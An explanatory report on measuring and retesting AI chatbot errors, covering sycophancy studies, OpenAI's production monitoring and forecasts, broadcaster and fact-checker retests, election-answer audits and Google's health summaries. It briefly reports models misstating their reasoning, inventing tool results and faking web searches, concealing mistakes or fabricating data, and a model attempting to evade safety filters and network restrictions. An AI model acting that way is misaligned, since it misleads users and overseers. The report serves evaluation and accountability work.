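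University of Arizona News' *Study: Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument* (2026) describes a study of seven older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Four of them corrected their errors every time they got a second chance. But all seven were more likely to accept repeated false statements about obscure topics, where users are least able to spot a mistake. Some alternated between accepting and rejecting the same false statement within a conversation, which the researchers called "reverberation". A user who stopped while the model was rejecting the statement would think the error had been corrected.

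DeepSeek-R1 appeared the easiest to persuade, but mainly because its sarcastic answers were hard to interpret. GPT-3.5 was the most vulnerable to repeated falsehoods, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the least. These models are now too old for the ranking to be of much use.

Users can also lead a model to accept a false statement without arguing for it. In an experiment its researchers describe in Stuff, a model first wrote true and false statements about a film or book, then checked them in a separate conversation. The researchers then mentioned one of the false statements in passing, for instance by saying they loved a scene that didn't exist. Models sometimes accepted statements they had already identified as false.

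### Learning from complaints in chat logs

Companies can also collect feedback without asking for ratings, by looking through conversations for users who complain, correct the chatbot or rephrase their question. This natural feedback is much more common than ratings, as the Google developers' use of their programming assistant showed.

A user's follow-up message is harder to interpret than a click. A user who rephrases a question may have received a bad answer, or may have realised that the question was unclear. When a chatbot gives in to a mistaken correction, the conversation can end the same way as after a valid one, with an apology from the chatbot and a satisfied user.

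User objections can be accurate enough to help find errors but too unreliable to train on directly. In the invented example above, a chatbot that is right 90% of the time receives 95 objections per 1,000 answers, of which 50 are correct and 45 mistaken. If the company trains the model to avoid every disputed answer, nearly half of the examples will teach it to avoid correct answers. But a reviewer who checks the disputed answers first will find errors about five times as fast as one who reads answers at random, because more than half of the disputed answers are wrong, compared with a tenth of all answers.

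Checking users' corrections is difficult to automate. If a company used an AI judge like the one in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' experiment to filter out mistaken corrections, it could easily discard some of the best corrections too.

### Whether better ratings would help

Cheng and colleagues recommend rewarding long-term benefits instead of immediate satisfaction, but they didn't test this, and the benefits are hard to measure. Long-term loyalty is a poor substitute measure, as the users who campaigned to keep GPT-4o showed. Williams and colleagues warn that training over longer conversations could make manipulation more effective. When they trained on conversations of up to ten steps, they saw no significant increase in harm, but the training was too unstable to settle the question.

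A more modest version is to ask for ratings later, once users have had time to discover the consequences. This should work well for the false booking, because a traveller without a ticket will change their rating. It would probably help less when a chatbot tells someone they were right and so they never apologise to a friend, because they may never find out that the advice was bad. None of these experiments tested delayed ratings.

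There is better evidence that more knowledgeable raters would help. Sharma and colleagues instructed a model to flatter users and generated 4,096 answers to each of the hardest misconceptions. The answer that the Claude 2 preference model picked as best was sycophantic about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% for an imaginary perfect judge that always preferred the truth. Real experts are expensive and would do worse than a perfect judge, but the difference shows how much room there is for improvement. The researchers also tried a cheap alternative, showing the preference model a conversation in which the user had explicitly asked for the truth. This reduced sycophancy too, though by much less than the perfect judge.

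Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest recruiting more representative raters and rebalancing the data so that it doesn't reward agreement where users need correction. The low preference for agreement among Community Alignment's annotators gives some support to the first suggestion. But that dataset's questions and answers also differed from those in the other two, so the choice of raters may not explain the result.

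Replacing human raters with AI judges doesn't necessarily solve the problem. The same researchers trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with judges that either emphasised or played down values such as supportiveness and social harmony. Emphasising these values raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points compared with playing them down. The effect was modest, and the researchers had selected values likely to cause it. Randomly chosen values sometimes raised inappropriate agreement and sometimes lowered it.

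The best results so far come from the separate sycophancy score that OpenAI used in training GPT-5. Developers can still use ratings to learn what people like, as long as another signal penalises answers that please users at the expense of accuracy.

Even perfect ratings wouldn't remove every cause of sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues found that it was present before the reinforcement learning stage, so earlier training probably contributes. It can also increase after training. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a profile of the user directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by 7 percentage points on average across 14 models. Chatbots that remember their users may therefore need separate tests with memory switched on.

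## How companies monitor real conversations

By monitoring its logs, a company can estimate the share of all real conversations in which a fault occurs, which it can't learn from ratings or complaints. Without that number, nobody can tell whether the fault in an embarrassing screenshot occurs in one conversation in a hundred or one in a million, or whether a fix made the fault rarer.

### From stored conversations to a rate

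Williams, Sheahan and colleagues explain how OpenAI estimates such rates in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. OpenAI starts by picking user messages at random from ChatGPT's traffic, along with the earlier part of each conversation. The choice has to be random because a sample of disputed or suspicious conversations would make faults look more common than they are. But the sample leaves out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. A fault that occurs mainly when people upload contracts, for example, would hardly show up.

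Software then removes account identifiers and other identifying details. Next, an AI grader reads each conversation alongside a written definition of one fault and decides whether the last answer has it. The researchers settle the definitions before they start counting. For some faults, the grader also reads the reasoning the chatbot wrote before answering.

People have to check the graders, but even experts disagree. When OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists judge more than 1,800 answers to users with serious mental health problems, the experts agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time, so no grader could agree with all of them on every answer.

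OpenAI uses the same graders when it replays the sampled messages with a new model before release, and again on live traffic afterwards.

### The trouble with counting rare faults

Even a very accurate grader can be mostly wrong about the conversations it flags. Suppose that 0.1% of conversations contain a fault, and that a grader catches 95% of those but also flags 1% of the sound ones. For 100,000 conversations, the results are:

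| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 999 | 1,094 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 98,901 | 98,906 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only about 9% of the flagged conversations are real cases. If the company reported the share flagged as the prevalence, its estimate would be 1.1%, eleven times the true rate.

The company can correct for this if it knows the grader's error rates. It subtracts the false-alarm rate from the share flagged, then divides by the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate: (1.094% − 1%) / (95% − 1%) = 0.1%. But a small mistake in the false-alarm rate can change the estimate a lot. If the company thinks the rate is 1% and it is really 1.1%, the estimate doubles to about 0.2%. If it is really 0.9%, the estimate falls slightly below zero.

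Having people read some of the flagged conversations is safer. Reading 200 of them would turn up about 17 real cases, enough to estimate roughly what share of flags are correct. Missed cases are much harder to find because only about one in 20,000 unflagged conversations is faulty. A second AI grader with the same error rates could recheck the flagged conversations and raise the share of real cases among those still flagged from 9% to 90%, but only if its mistakes were independent of the first grader's. Two graders built on similar models will probably make many of the same mistakes.

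False alarms can also hide a successful fix. If the company halves the number of conversations with the fault in this example, the number flagged falls by only 4%, from 1,094 to 1,047. Someone watching only the flags could easily conclude that the fix had failed.

### Users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates for three rare kinds of conversation and reports the results of a GPT-5 update meant to handle them better. The last column covers sets of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations.

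| Sign of distress | Weekly users | Messages | Fall in bad answers, live traffic | Bad answers on difficult tests, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 65% | 73%, 8% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% | 65% | 23%, 9% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | about 80% | 50%, 3% |

The percentages of users and messages show how many people may be in trouble, but they don't measure how often ChatGPT responds badly to them. OpenAI published only the relative decrease in these failures on live traffic, as it had for sycophancy.

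OpenAI acknowledges the problem of false alarms and compares it to testing for a rare disease, but gives no false-alarm rate. If 0.01% of messages were real cases, the grader in the invented example would raise about 1,000 false alarms for every 10 real cases. OpenAI's estimates are meaningful only if its method is much more precise than that. The company describes the estimates as initial and says they may change significantly as its methods improve.

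The update looked better on the difficult tests than on live traffic in two of the three areas. Bad answers about psychosis or mania fell by 89% on the tests and 65% in real use, and those about emotional reliance fell by 94% and 80%. This isn't surprising. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* says that the company built such tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, and that the error rates don't represent average traffic. Such tests also favour the next model, because a model that fails just as often as the old one, but in different conversations, will still score better on a collection of the old one's failures.

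### Forecasts for a new model

Replaying a random sample of conversations avoids this bias. OpenAI's researchers published an early version of these production evaluations, which they build from real traffic, in December 2025. For GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, they forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour and compared them with about 700,000 live conversations. They made the final forecasts after the release, but before looking at the live results. These are some of the rates per 100,000 answers:

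| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| States something as true that its own reasoning treats as untrue | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Presents uncertain information as certain | 244 | 339 | 247 |
| Misstates or invents the results of a tool, such as a web search | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Encourages harmful dependence on the chatbot | 13 | 11 | 32 |
| Reinforces delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |

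The forecast correctly showed invented tool results tripling but missed the rise in answers that encourage dependence, which became about two and a half times as common. Across several releases, the typical forecast was too high or too low by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4, which was too low by a factor of 21, concerned the model using its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The researchers attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the live product, which engineers can probably reduce.

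Assuming that nothing would change worked about as well overall as the simulation, which did better in 11 of the 20 categories. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues stress that the simulation did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. But nobody knows before a release which categories those will be, and picking them afterwards puts a forecast of no change at a disadvantage.

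The simulation compares more favourably with difficult test prompts. Over three releases, the researchers looked at banned content whose live rate had changed by at least that much. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, while the difficult prompts did so in 7. This gives some support to OpenAI's decision in August 2026 to trust live results over GPT-5.6 Sol's worse score in simulated conversations about self-harm. The support is limited because the two methods did equally well on self-harm itself.

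The company also uses an automated audit to search the replayed answers for faults that nobody has defined yet. The audit would have caught the calculator trick before it reached users in GPT-5.1. It found nothing new in the live GPT-5.4 conversations, and the researchers estimate that it would have detected any new kind of misalignment affecting more than about one answer in 35,000. That estimate assumes the audit detects any problem that appears at least ten times, which is a strong assumption when nobody knows what the audit should look for.

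Rates from different studies are hard to compare, even within one company. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.03% of messages showed signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT. In March 2026, about 0.03% of GPT-5.4's answers encouraged harmful dependence. The two studies covered different models and users, and they probably also used different definitions. If the rates were directly comparable, they would mean that ChatGPT gave a bad answer almost every time the subject came up.

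Outsiders can make rougher forecasts. The same researchers replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to publication. The resulting forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's own recent data. They were right about which of two models would behave better 64% of the time, versus 50% by chance.

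### Factual errors leave few traces

The most common misbehaviour in the GPT-5.4 figures covers only cases in which the model's written reasoning conflicts with what it told the user, so it does not measure factual errors in general. If a chatbot gives the same wrong date in its reasoning and its answer, there is no conflict to detect, and the grader may make the same mistake. Counting ordinary errors requires the right answers or a reliable way of finding them, which is practical for a fixed set of questions but very expensive for a random sample of everything people ask.

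OpenAI's test on user-flagged conversations is a fixed set of this kind. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer factual errors on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to repeat the flagged ones. The company expects error rates on this test to be much higher than in ordinary use. It has kept the test in later safety reports, including *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (both October 2026). The test can include only errors that users noticed, so a model could improve on it while still making many of the plausible mistakes that users miss.

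OpenAI's launch announcement for Astra also gave a hallucination rate, the share of answers with invented or false claims. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the page. Astra's rate was 4.2% at first, then 2%, then 4.2% again. GPT-5.6 Sol's went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact version of the model, the setup and the run. That is a fair point about evaluations in general, but it means readers can learn very little from the difference between 2% and 4.2%. Both models' rates moved in the same direction each time, so a change in how OpenAI ran or graded the test seems more likely than chance.

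Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that Astra's safety report barely describes the hallucination test and doesn't even give the number of questions. With 500 questions, chance alone could easily move a 4.2% error rate by more than a percentage point, whereas with 5,000 it would rarely move the rate by much more than half a point.

Anthropic's published results also come largely from tests. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 declined to answer factual questions from memory less often than Mythos 5 did. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net accuracy score was slightly lower. An error rate alone would not show this trade-off, because a model can avoid errors by declining to answer. Users who would rather have no answer than a false one might well prefer the older model.

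Anthropic does publish figures from real use for other kinds of misbehaviour. When it monitored its own staff's use of Claude Opus 5, it found that the model tried to get around safety filters or network restrictions, or to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs. Detecting these attempts doesn't require checking whether the model's statements about history or chemistry are correct. Anthropic also found a surprising number of cases in which Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure about.

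Companies also sometimes disclose individual cases. *"Not solved": OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI described six cases in which its models concealed mistakes or made up data, and set out how it would report such incidents in future. Such cases can help engineers diagnose a fault, but they don't show how common it is.

### Faults that no single answer reveals

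Monitoring works best when the evidence is in the conversation. A grader can detect a hostile tone, a dangerous topic or a user's third complaint about the same thing. It can also detect harm that users don't object to, even in conversations they rate highly.

Sycophancy is harder to grade, because the grader has to decide how much praise the user's work deserved. OpenAI has measured it on live traffic, but it isn't one of the 20 categories in the forecasting study. The closest categories are reinforcing delusions and encouraging dependence, which are much more extreme than telling someone that a mediocre business plan is brilliant.

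Commercial bias is even harder to detect. In a hypothetical example, a chatbot recommends a certain hotel chain in 25% of its answers about where to stay, and in 30% after the chain pays to be favored. The payment accounts for 5 of the 30 recommendations in every 100 answers, but nobody can tell which 5. A grader that reads one answer at a time therefore cannot detect the bias, even if it reads every conversation.

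The company could detect this bias by replaying the same hotel questions with and without the sponsor's instructions and comparing how often the chain comes up in each set of answers. About 1,250 answers from each version would give it roughly a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference, far fewer than the 1.3 million conversations in OpenAI's study. OpenAI notes that its replay method could measure any property of a model's behaviour, not just the 20 in the study. Commercial bias is not among those 20, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures for distress, misbehaviour and factual errors don't measure it either.

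## Repeat tests of news and election answers

OpenAI can replay old conversations with a new model. Outsiders can't, but they can ask a chatbot the same questions again and see whether its answers improve. Broadcasters, fact-checkers and election researchers have all tried this, and their work is the closest thing the public has to a retest of factual errors. None of them knew what the companies had changed between rounds, so it is hard to tell from their results whether the companies fixed any errors deliberately.

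### The BBC's two rounds

In a test published in February 2025, the BBC found significant issues in 51% of the answers that ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and the search chatbot Perplexity gave to questions about the news. The BBC also suggested that the AI companies might not know how many errors their products make, according to The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact-checking in BBC news study*.

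The BBC then ran a second, much larger round with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. The EBU published the results that October in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Twenty-two broadcasters from 18 countries took part, working in 14 languages. In late May and early June, each put 30 core questions, chosen from ones audiences had asked, to the same four chatbots. In its prompts, each broadcaster told the chatbots to use its own reporting where possible. The chatbots gave more than 3,000 answers, including answers to extra local questions, and the main figures are based on the 2,709 answers to the core questions.

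Journalists at each broadcaster judged the answers on accuracy, sourcing, context, whether they separated opinion from fact, and whether they attributed views to the broadcaster that its reporting didn't contain. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31%, and significant accuracy problems affected 20%. An answer could fail on sourcing because it linked to a page that didn't support a true statement, so the 45% is not the share of answers that were false. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, against 30–37% for the other chatbots, mainly because 72% of its answers had significant sourcing problems. When Radio France asked it whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini quoted a satirical radio segment as if it were news and linked to a British newspaper's video that contained none of the information.

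The researchers measured change only within the BBC's own results, where the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37%. That 14-point fall is more than twice the 6-point difference between the BBC's earlier 51% and the later 45% for all broadcasters. The 45% is not a fair comparison because it includes 21 other broadcasters, most of them working in other languages, with their own journalists as judges and their own websites as the preferred source. If chatbots handle Georgian or Lithuanian news worse than British news, adding those countries raises the rate even when no chatbot has changed.

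Even the BBC-to-BBC comparison isn't a strict retest. At least some of the questions were new, since one core question asked how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake of March 2025, which happened after the first study came out. The researchers also switched to the chatbots' free versions for the second round. The BBC put only 30 core questions to four chatbots, which gives 120 answers. With so few, chance alone could easily move a rate of 37% by 9 points either way. The fall is bigger than that, so the chatbots probably got better at answering the BBC's questions, but the exact size of the improvement is uncertain.

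The figures don't show that the BBC's first report caused the improvement. The companies were releasing new models and changing their search tools during those months, so some answers would have improved without the report. Access to the BBC's website may also affect the results. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, an audit of 12,600 news answers from six chatbots, found that 28.5% of Grok 4's answers cited the BBC, compared with 0.2% of GPT-5's. The Stanford researchers say the gap is almost certainly due to differences in scraping policy and licensing. A chatbot that gained access to BBC pages between the two rounds could have scored better with the same model.

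To find out whether publicity helps get errors corrected, the BBC would need a comparison group. It could publish half the errors it found, keep the other half private for a few months, and then retest both. If the published errors disappeared faster, publication would be the likely reason.

### Before and after a fact check

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact came closer to a proper before-and-after test, because it followed individual errors. It began testing in February 2026 and published its analysis in August. Just before publishing a fact check, its reporters wrote a neutral question that a reader might ask about the claim and put it to ChatGPT 5, Grok 4 and three versions of Gemini. They asked again after the fact check was online.

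In the first five months they recorded 39 major errors. The published lists contain 33 entries from before the fact checks and six from after, and some entries cover several models. Grok appears in 23 of the 33 earlier entries. Many errors involved pictures and videos. Grok identified a fire near Glasgow Central Station as an Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv. Some errors had little to do with the claim in question. One Gemini model correctly answered that there were no reports of Prince William challenging the mayor of London over the city's priorities. It then added that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs, and it linked to fake news articles as evidence.

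These are some of the results from before and after publication:

| Claim | Wrong before the fact check | After the fact check |
|---|---|---|
| A fake picture of a broken Ryanair cabin window is real | Grok, ChatGPT, Gemini 2.5 Pro | All three right |
| A Green Party campaign video in Bengali shows an election celebration | Grok, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Both right |
| An AI-generated image of Earth from the Artemis II mission is real | Grok, ChatGPT, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok right, both Gemini models still wrong |
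| Footage of a 2020 market fire is AI-generated | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Still wrong |
| An AI-generated video of a cost-of-living protest is real | Grok | Still wrong |
| A fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant is real | Grok, ChatGPT, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Grok still wrong |

The corrected answers often cited Full Fact's own articles, which is good evidence that the articles caused the corrections. The chatbot found the new article in a web search, so nobody at the AI company had to notice the error or change anything. Such a correction fixes only the error that the article covers. Grok can now explain that one picture of Earth is fake, but it is no better at recognising other fake pictures and will probably need somebody to debunk the next one too.

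One corrected answer contained a new error. Grok correctly said that Keir Starmer had not banned New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, from the UK, but falsely claimed that Mamdani had accused the country of having "lost its moral compass". After the fact check, Grok no longer made that claim but said that Mamdani was not the mayor of New York, an error that a retest for the false quotation alone would have missed.

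Full Fact's lists went from 33 entries to six, but they can't be used to calculate a correction rate because Full Fact didn't publish how many claims it tested or how many of the wrong answers it checked again.

The companies objected to the method. Full Fact had tested the models through their APIs, the connections that software developers use. OpenAI said this wasn't the typical ChatGPT experience, and that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the pictures and videos themselves. The complaint about links is reasonable for image recognition, because a model that can't open a link can't see what the post shows. But the models made confident claims about the pictures when they should have said they couldn't see them.

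Google said that the Gemini models were out of date and that the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company retested them. The first point is only partly right, because Gemini 3.1 Pro belonged to what was then Google's newest generation and produced two of the errors that persisted. A more serious problem is that Google ran its retest after Full Fact got in touch, when debunkings of the claims were already online. The retest may well show that the website's answers were right by then, but not that they had been right while the claims were spreading, when people were most likely to ask. X did not respond to Full Fact's questions about Grok.

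### Answers that change from day to day

A before-and-after test relies on the assumption that a chatbot's answer stays the same unless something changes it. Full Fact has since started to examine that assumption with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions that it puts to leading chatbots every day. Among other qualities, it scores consistency, which Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* defines as giving materially the same answer over time and across different wordings of the question.

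Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* gives the first results. The charity asked chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers, and its staff graded the answers by hand. Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central piece of misinformation behind some of the more sensitive questions. But chatbots sometimes gave outdated figures or policies as current, or presented rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Answers were clearly inconsistent in only a handful of cases, including one in which a model stopped giving a coherent answer altogether.

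Most answers to these questions didn't vary widely from day to day, but the exceptions make it hard to tell whether a company has fixed an error. A user who complains about a wrong answer on Sunday and gets the right one on Monday will think the complaint worked, even if the company changed nothing.

Chatbots can give different answers to the same question. SciTechDaily's *ChatGPT Was Asked the Same Question 10 Times. The Answers Kept Changing* describes an experiment by Mesut Cicek and colleagues in which ChatGPT contradicted itself across repetitions. Answers vary partly because chatbots usually choose their words with some randomness. They also vary because search results change and companies update their models.

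The rarer an error is, the more correct answers a tester needs to show that it is gone. The following table assumes that the error has not been fixed and that each answer is independent of the others.

| Share of answers with the error | Chance that a single retest looks clean | Clean retests in a row needed before luck is an unlikely explanation (under 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 90% | 29 |
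| 1% | 99% | 299 |

Asking a chatbot the same question every day for ten weeks gives 70 answers. If all 70 were right, its real error rate on that question would probably be below about 4%, though not necessarily zero.

Assuming that repeat tests are independent overstates how much can be learned by running them all at once. Asking a question 29 times in an hour mostly tests the randomness in the model's choice of words, because the search results will hardly change in that time. Asking once a day for 29 days also tests the effect of changing search results, but the company may replace the model during that period. A careful retest would do some of both.

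Random variation also makes fixes look more successful than they are, because testers go back to the answers that were wrong the first time. If a model gets each of 40 questions wrong half the time, it will fail about 20 in the first round. It will get about 10 of those right in the second round, and a tester who rechecks only the earlier failures will report that half the errors have gone. The model will also get about 10 of the other 20 questions wrong in the second round, but the tester won't see those errors. This could explain some of the corrections in Full Fact's earlier trial, though probably not the ones in which the chatbot cited the fact check.

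### Voting questions before the 2026 midterms

Questions about how to vote suit repeated tests because officials publish the right answers. A single outdated date in a chatbot's reply can do real damage.

States United, an American non-profit that works on elections, ran two rounds of tests before the November 2026 midterms. Its *AI and Elections* found factual errors in 6.9% of answers from Google's AI summaries and 8.2% of those from ChatGPT in the first round, in September and October 2025. It found none in the second round, in January and February 2026.

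The first round covered six states and three questions: how to register, when the primary election is and when the general election is. The second covered three of those states and added questions such as how to vote by mail and who the candidates are. During the second round, Google also replaced many of its written summaries with a bare list of links. All 79 answers collected through one of the test accounts were lists of this kind. Such a list contains no claim about registration deadlines that could be wrong, so counting it as an accurate answer makes a low error rate easier to achieve.

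The improvement is more convincing for ChatGPT, which kept giving written answers. It made no factual errors in the second round, which included all three of the original questions. The main doubt is whether the errors of 2025 came mostly from the three states that the researchers dropped. When the researchers asked who was running for governor, ChatGPT still left out declared candidates 88.9% of the time, but they counted those answers as incomplete, not inaccurate.

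A study from October 2026 had less favourable results. The non-profit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG) commissioned the Dewey Square Group to put real voters' questions to seven AI products, and NPR, the American public radio network, reported the results on 2 November, the day before the election. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarises NPR's report, 13.9% of answers about the practicalities of voting were outdated or inaccurate. In 5.9% of answers, the mistakes might cause someone who relied on them to miss a deadline or turn up on the wrong day.

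Error rates differed widely between products. Claude gave wrong or outdated information about voting one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. Claude and Copilot together produced three quarters of the clear errors. In one case Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones, so voters who relied on them could have missed the chance to register.

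Anthropic replied that IFPG had done part of its research through an API, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. OpenAI and Google made the same objection to Full Fact. IFPG had anticipated it, and told NPR that it had checked Claude's answers through the API against those on the website and found them comparable. Outsiders can't check this internal comparison, but it does weaken the objection.

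In its own test, NPR asked five chatbots whom to vote for in New York. All of them declined at first. When NPR added that the user was in a hurry, or pressed a little further, every chatbot except Gemini gave a list of candidates to at least some of the invented voters. IFPG's researchers call these "leaky refusals". A company that retested only the original wording would have concluded that its rule against recommending candidates was working.

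OpenAI said that NPR's experiment deliberately sought a particular response and didn't represent how most voters use ChatGPT. Anthropic said that Claude's two lists were responses to criteria in the prompts, and that requests for advice on whom or what to vote for made up about 0.01% of American Claude conversations in one week of September. These objections to NPR's test have some merit, because it was small and pressed the chatbots repeatedly. But Anthropic's figure doesn't show how many people ask about deadlines or polling places. ISD, a research group that studies disinformation, also reports in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) that a low share of American voters knowingly turn to chatbots for political information, but it expects that share to grow.

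Two of the companies described changes. Anthropic had recently updated the default instructions on Claude's website to improve its responses to requests for voting advice, and Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections. According to Bot Mutiny, neither company gave results from before and after the change. IFPG's study is continuing, so a later round might show whether the answers improved, though most of the people who needed the answers have already voted.

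### Why the error rates can't be compared

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, has the longest of these series. It regularly tests leading chatbots on false claims that are circulating online. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reported that ten chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. By January 2026 the rate was just over 28% across 11 chatbots, according to its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026).

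Someone who put these figures in a row with the others could tell almost any story about whether chatbots are improving:

| Test | Questions | What counted as a fault | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBU, mid-2025 | Current news, using a named broadcaster | Any significant issue, including sourcing | 45% |
| NewsGuard, August 2025 | False claims in circulation | Repeating the claim | 35% |
| NewsGuard, January 2026 | Ten newer false claims | Repeating the claim | Over 28% |
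| States United, early 2026 | Voting and candidates in three states | Any verifiable factual error | 0% |
| IFPG, October 2026 | Practicalities of voting | Outdated or inaccurate information | 13.9% |

The choice of questions alone can produce differences this large. The EBU's journalists found significant issues other than sourcing in 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war, but in only 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. At those rates, chatbots would fail about 40% of the time on a test with eight questions as hard as the first and two as easy as the second. The same chatbots would fail about 17% of the time on a test with two hard questions and eight easy ones.

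NewsGuard's method changes little between audits, so its figures are easier to compare with each other than with anyone else's. But each audit tests only ten false claims, and the claims change with the news. If every chatbot repeats one claim and none repeats its replacement in the next audit, the rate drops by 10 percentage points even though the chatbots haven't changed.

The apparent doubling in 2025 has another partial explanation. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that between the two audits the companies had given their chatbots web access and made them decline fewer questions. An invented example shows why the second change matters. A chatbot receives 100 questions about false claims, declines 40, answers 45 correctly and repeats the false claim 15 times. A year later it declines none, answers 75 correctly and repeats the false claim 25 times. The headline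 rate rises from 15% to 25%, but a quarter of the answers it gave were wrong in both years. The older version would still probably be better for a voter who could look up an election deadline on an official website when the chatbot declined to answer.

Using exactly the same questions every time would make results comparable, but a company that has the questions can correct just those answers. AI companies want to see what they got wrong, and engineers can't do much with a bare percentage. When the news-testing company Forum AI published a critical study of chatbots in May 2026, Anthropic said it would welcome the chance to review the underlying data, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). Full Fact publishes its benchmark questions along with the correct answers, so a better score next year could mean that chatbots have become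 more accurate or just that companies have corrected those 22 answers. A tester could guard against this by publishing half of the questions, keeping the other half secret and repeating both. If only the published half improved, the company would have corrected those answers without making the chatbot more accurate in general.

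## Google's health summaries and false claims about named people

In January 2026, after the *Guardian* criticised its health information, Google removed summaries that the newspaper had quoted, but similar searches still produced summaries at first. People face the same problem when chatbots make false claims about them, because a company may deal with the sentence they complained about and then publish another version of it.

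### Health advice above the search results

AI Overviews are summaries that Google generates with its AI and places above the ordinary search results. Soon after their launch in May 2024, some included advice to put glue on pizza and eat rocks, according to Thurrott's *Google Turns Off Some AI Overviews Following Reports of “Dangerous” Medical Information*. Few people would have followed that advice, but the errors that the *Guardian* reported in January 2026 were much more plausible.

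One summary told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods, according to The Guardian's *Alarm at false health advice on Google AI* (2026). Health Tech World's *Google's AI health summaries risk patient harm, investigation reveals* (2026) reports that specialists said this was the opposite of standard advice and could increase patients' risk of dying. Another summary wrongly listed the Pap test as a test for vaginal cancer. The mental health charity Mind said some summaries about psychosis and eating disorders gave "very dangerous advice".

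Charities and medical specialists identified these errors, and a journalist collected them. Patients were badly placed to notice a mistake in, for example, advice on diet for pancreatic cancer, because they were searching for information they didn't have. The errors also didn't appear every time. The Eve Appeal, a cancer charity, found that the same search produced different summaries drawn from different sources, according to Slashdot's *Google AI Overviews Put People at Risk of Harm* (2026).

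The liver test summaries were wrong in a less obvious way. They gave normal ranges without allowing for a patient's age, sex, ethnicity or nationality, so someone with serious liver disease could have compared their results with the wrong range and concluded that they were healthy. Every number might be correct for some patients, and a checker who only compared the numbers with the cited web page could easily have missed the error.

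Gregory (2026) reported in *Google ditches some AI health summaries after experts' alarm* that Google had removed some of the summaries by 12 January. They no longer appeared for "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" or for the same question about "liver function tests". The *Guardian* then tried "lft reference range" and "lft test reference range", using the common abbreviation for liver function test, and still got summaries, according to TechBriefly (2026). *Google Removes AI Overviews for Select Health Searches After Safety Probe*, from Particle.news, reports that later checks found these summaries had stopped appearing too.

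This was a proper retest, and it showed people outside Google that the first removal had fixed only specific searches. The scope of the second removal is less clear. Google may have added two more phrases to a list, or it may have changed how it handles all questions about liver tests. A few searches about kidney or thyroid tests would have helped show how far the change extended, because their normal ranges also depend on the patient and the laboratory.

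Google told the *Guardian* that it doesn't comment on individual removals and that it makes broad improvements when AI Overviews miss some context. It had already disputed the first report, saying that many of the examples were "incomplete screenshots" and that the vast majority of its summaries were factual. The complete summaries would have settled the point about screenshots. Judging whether the broad improvements worked is harder, because it requires error rates from before and after.

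Gregory later reported in the same newspaper that Google was playing down its warnings that the medical advice might be wrong (*Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*).

### False biographies and invented lawsuits

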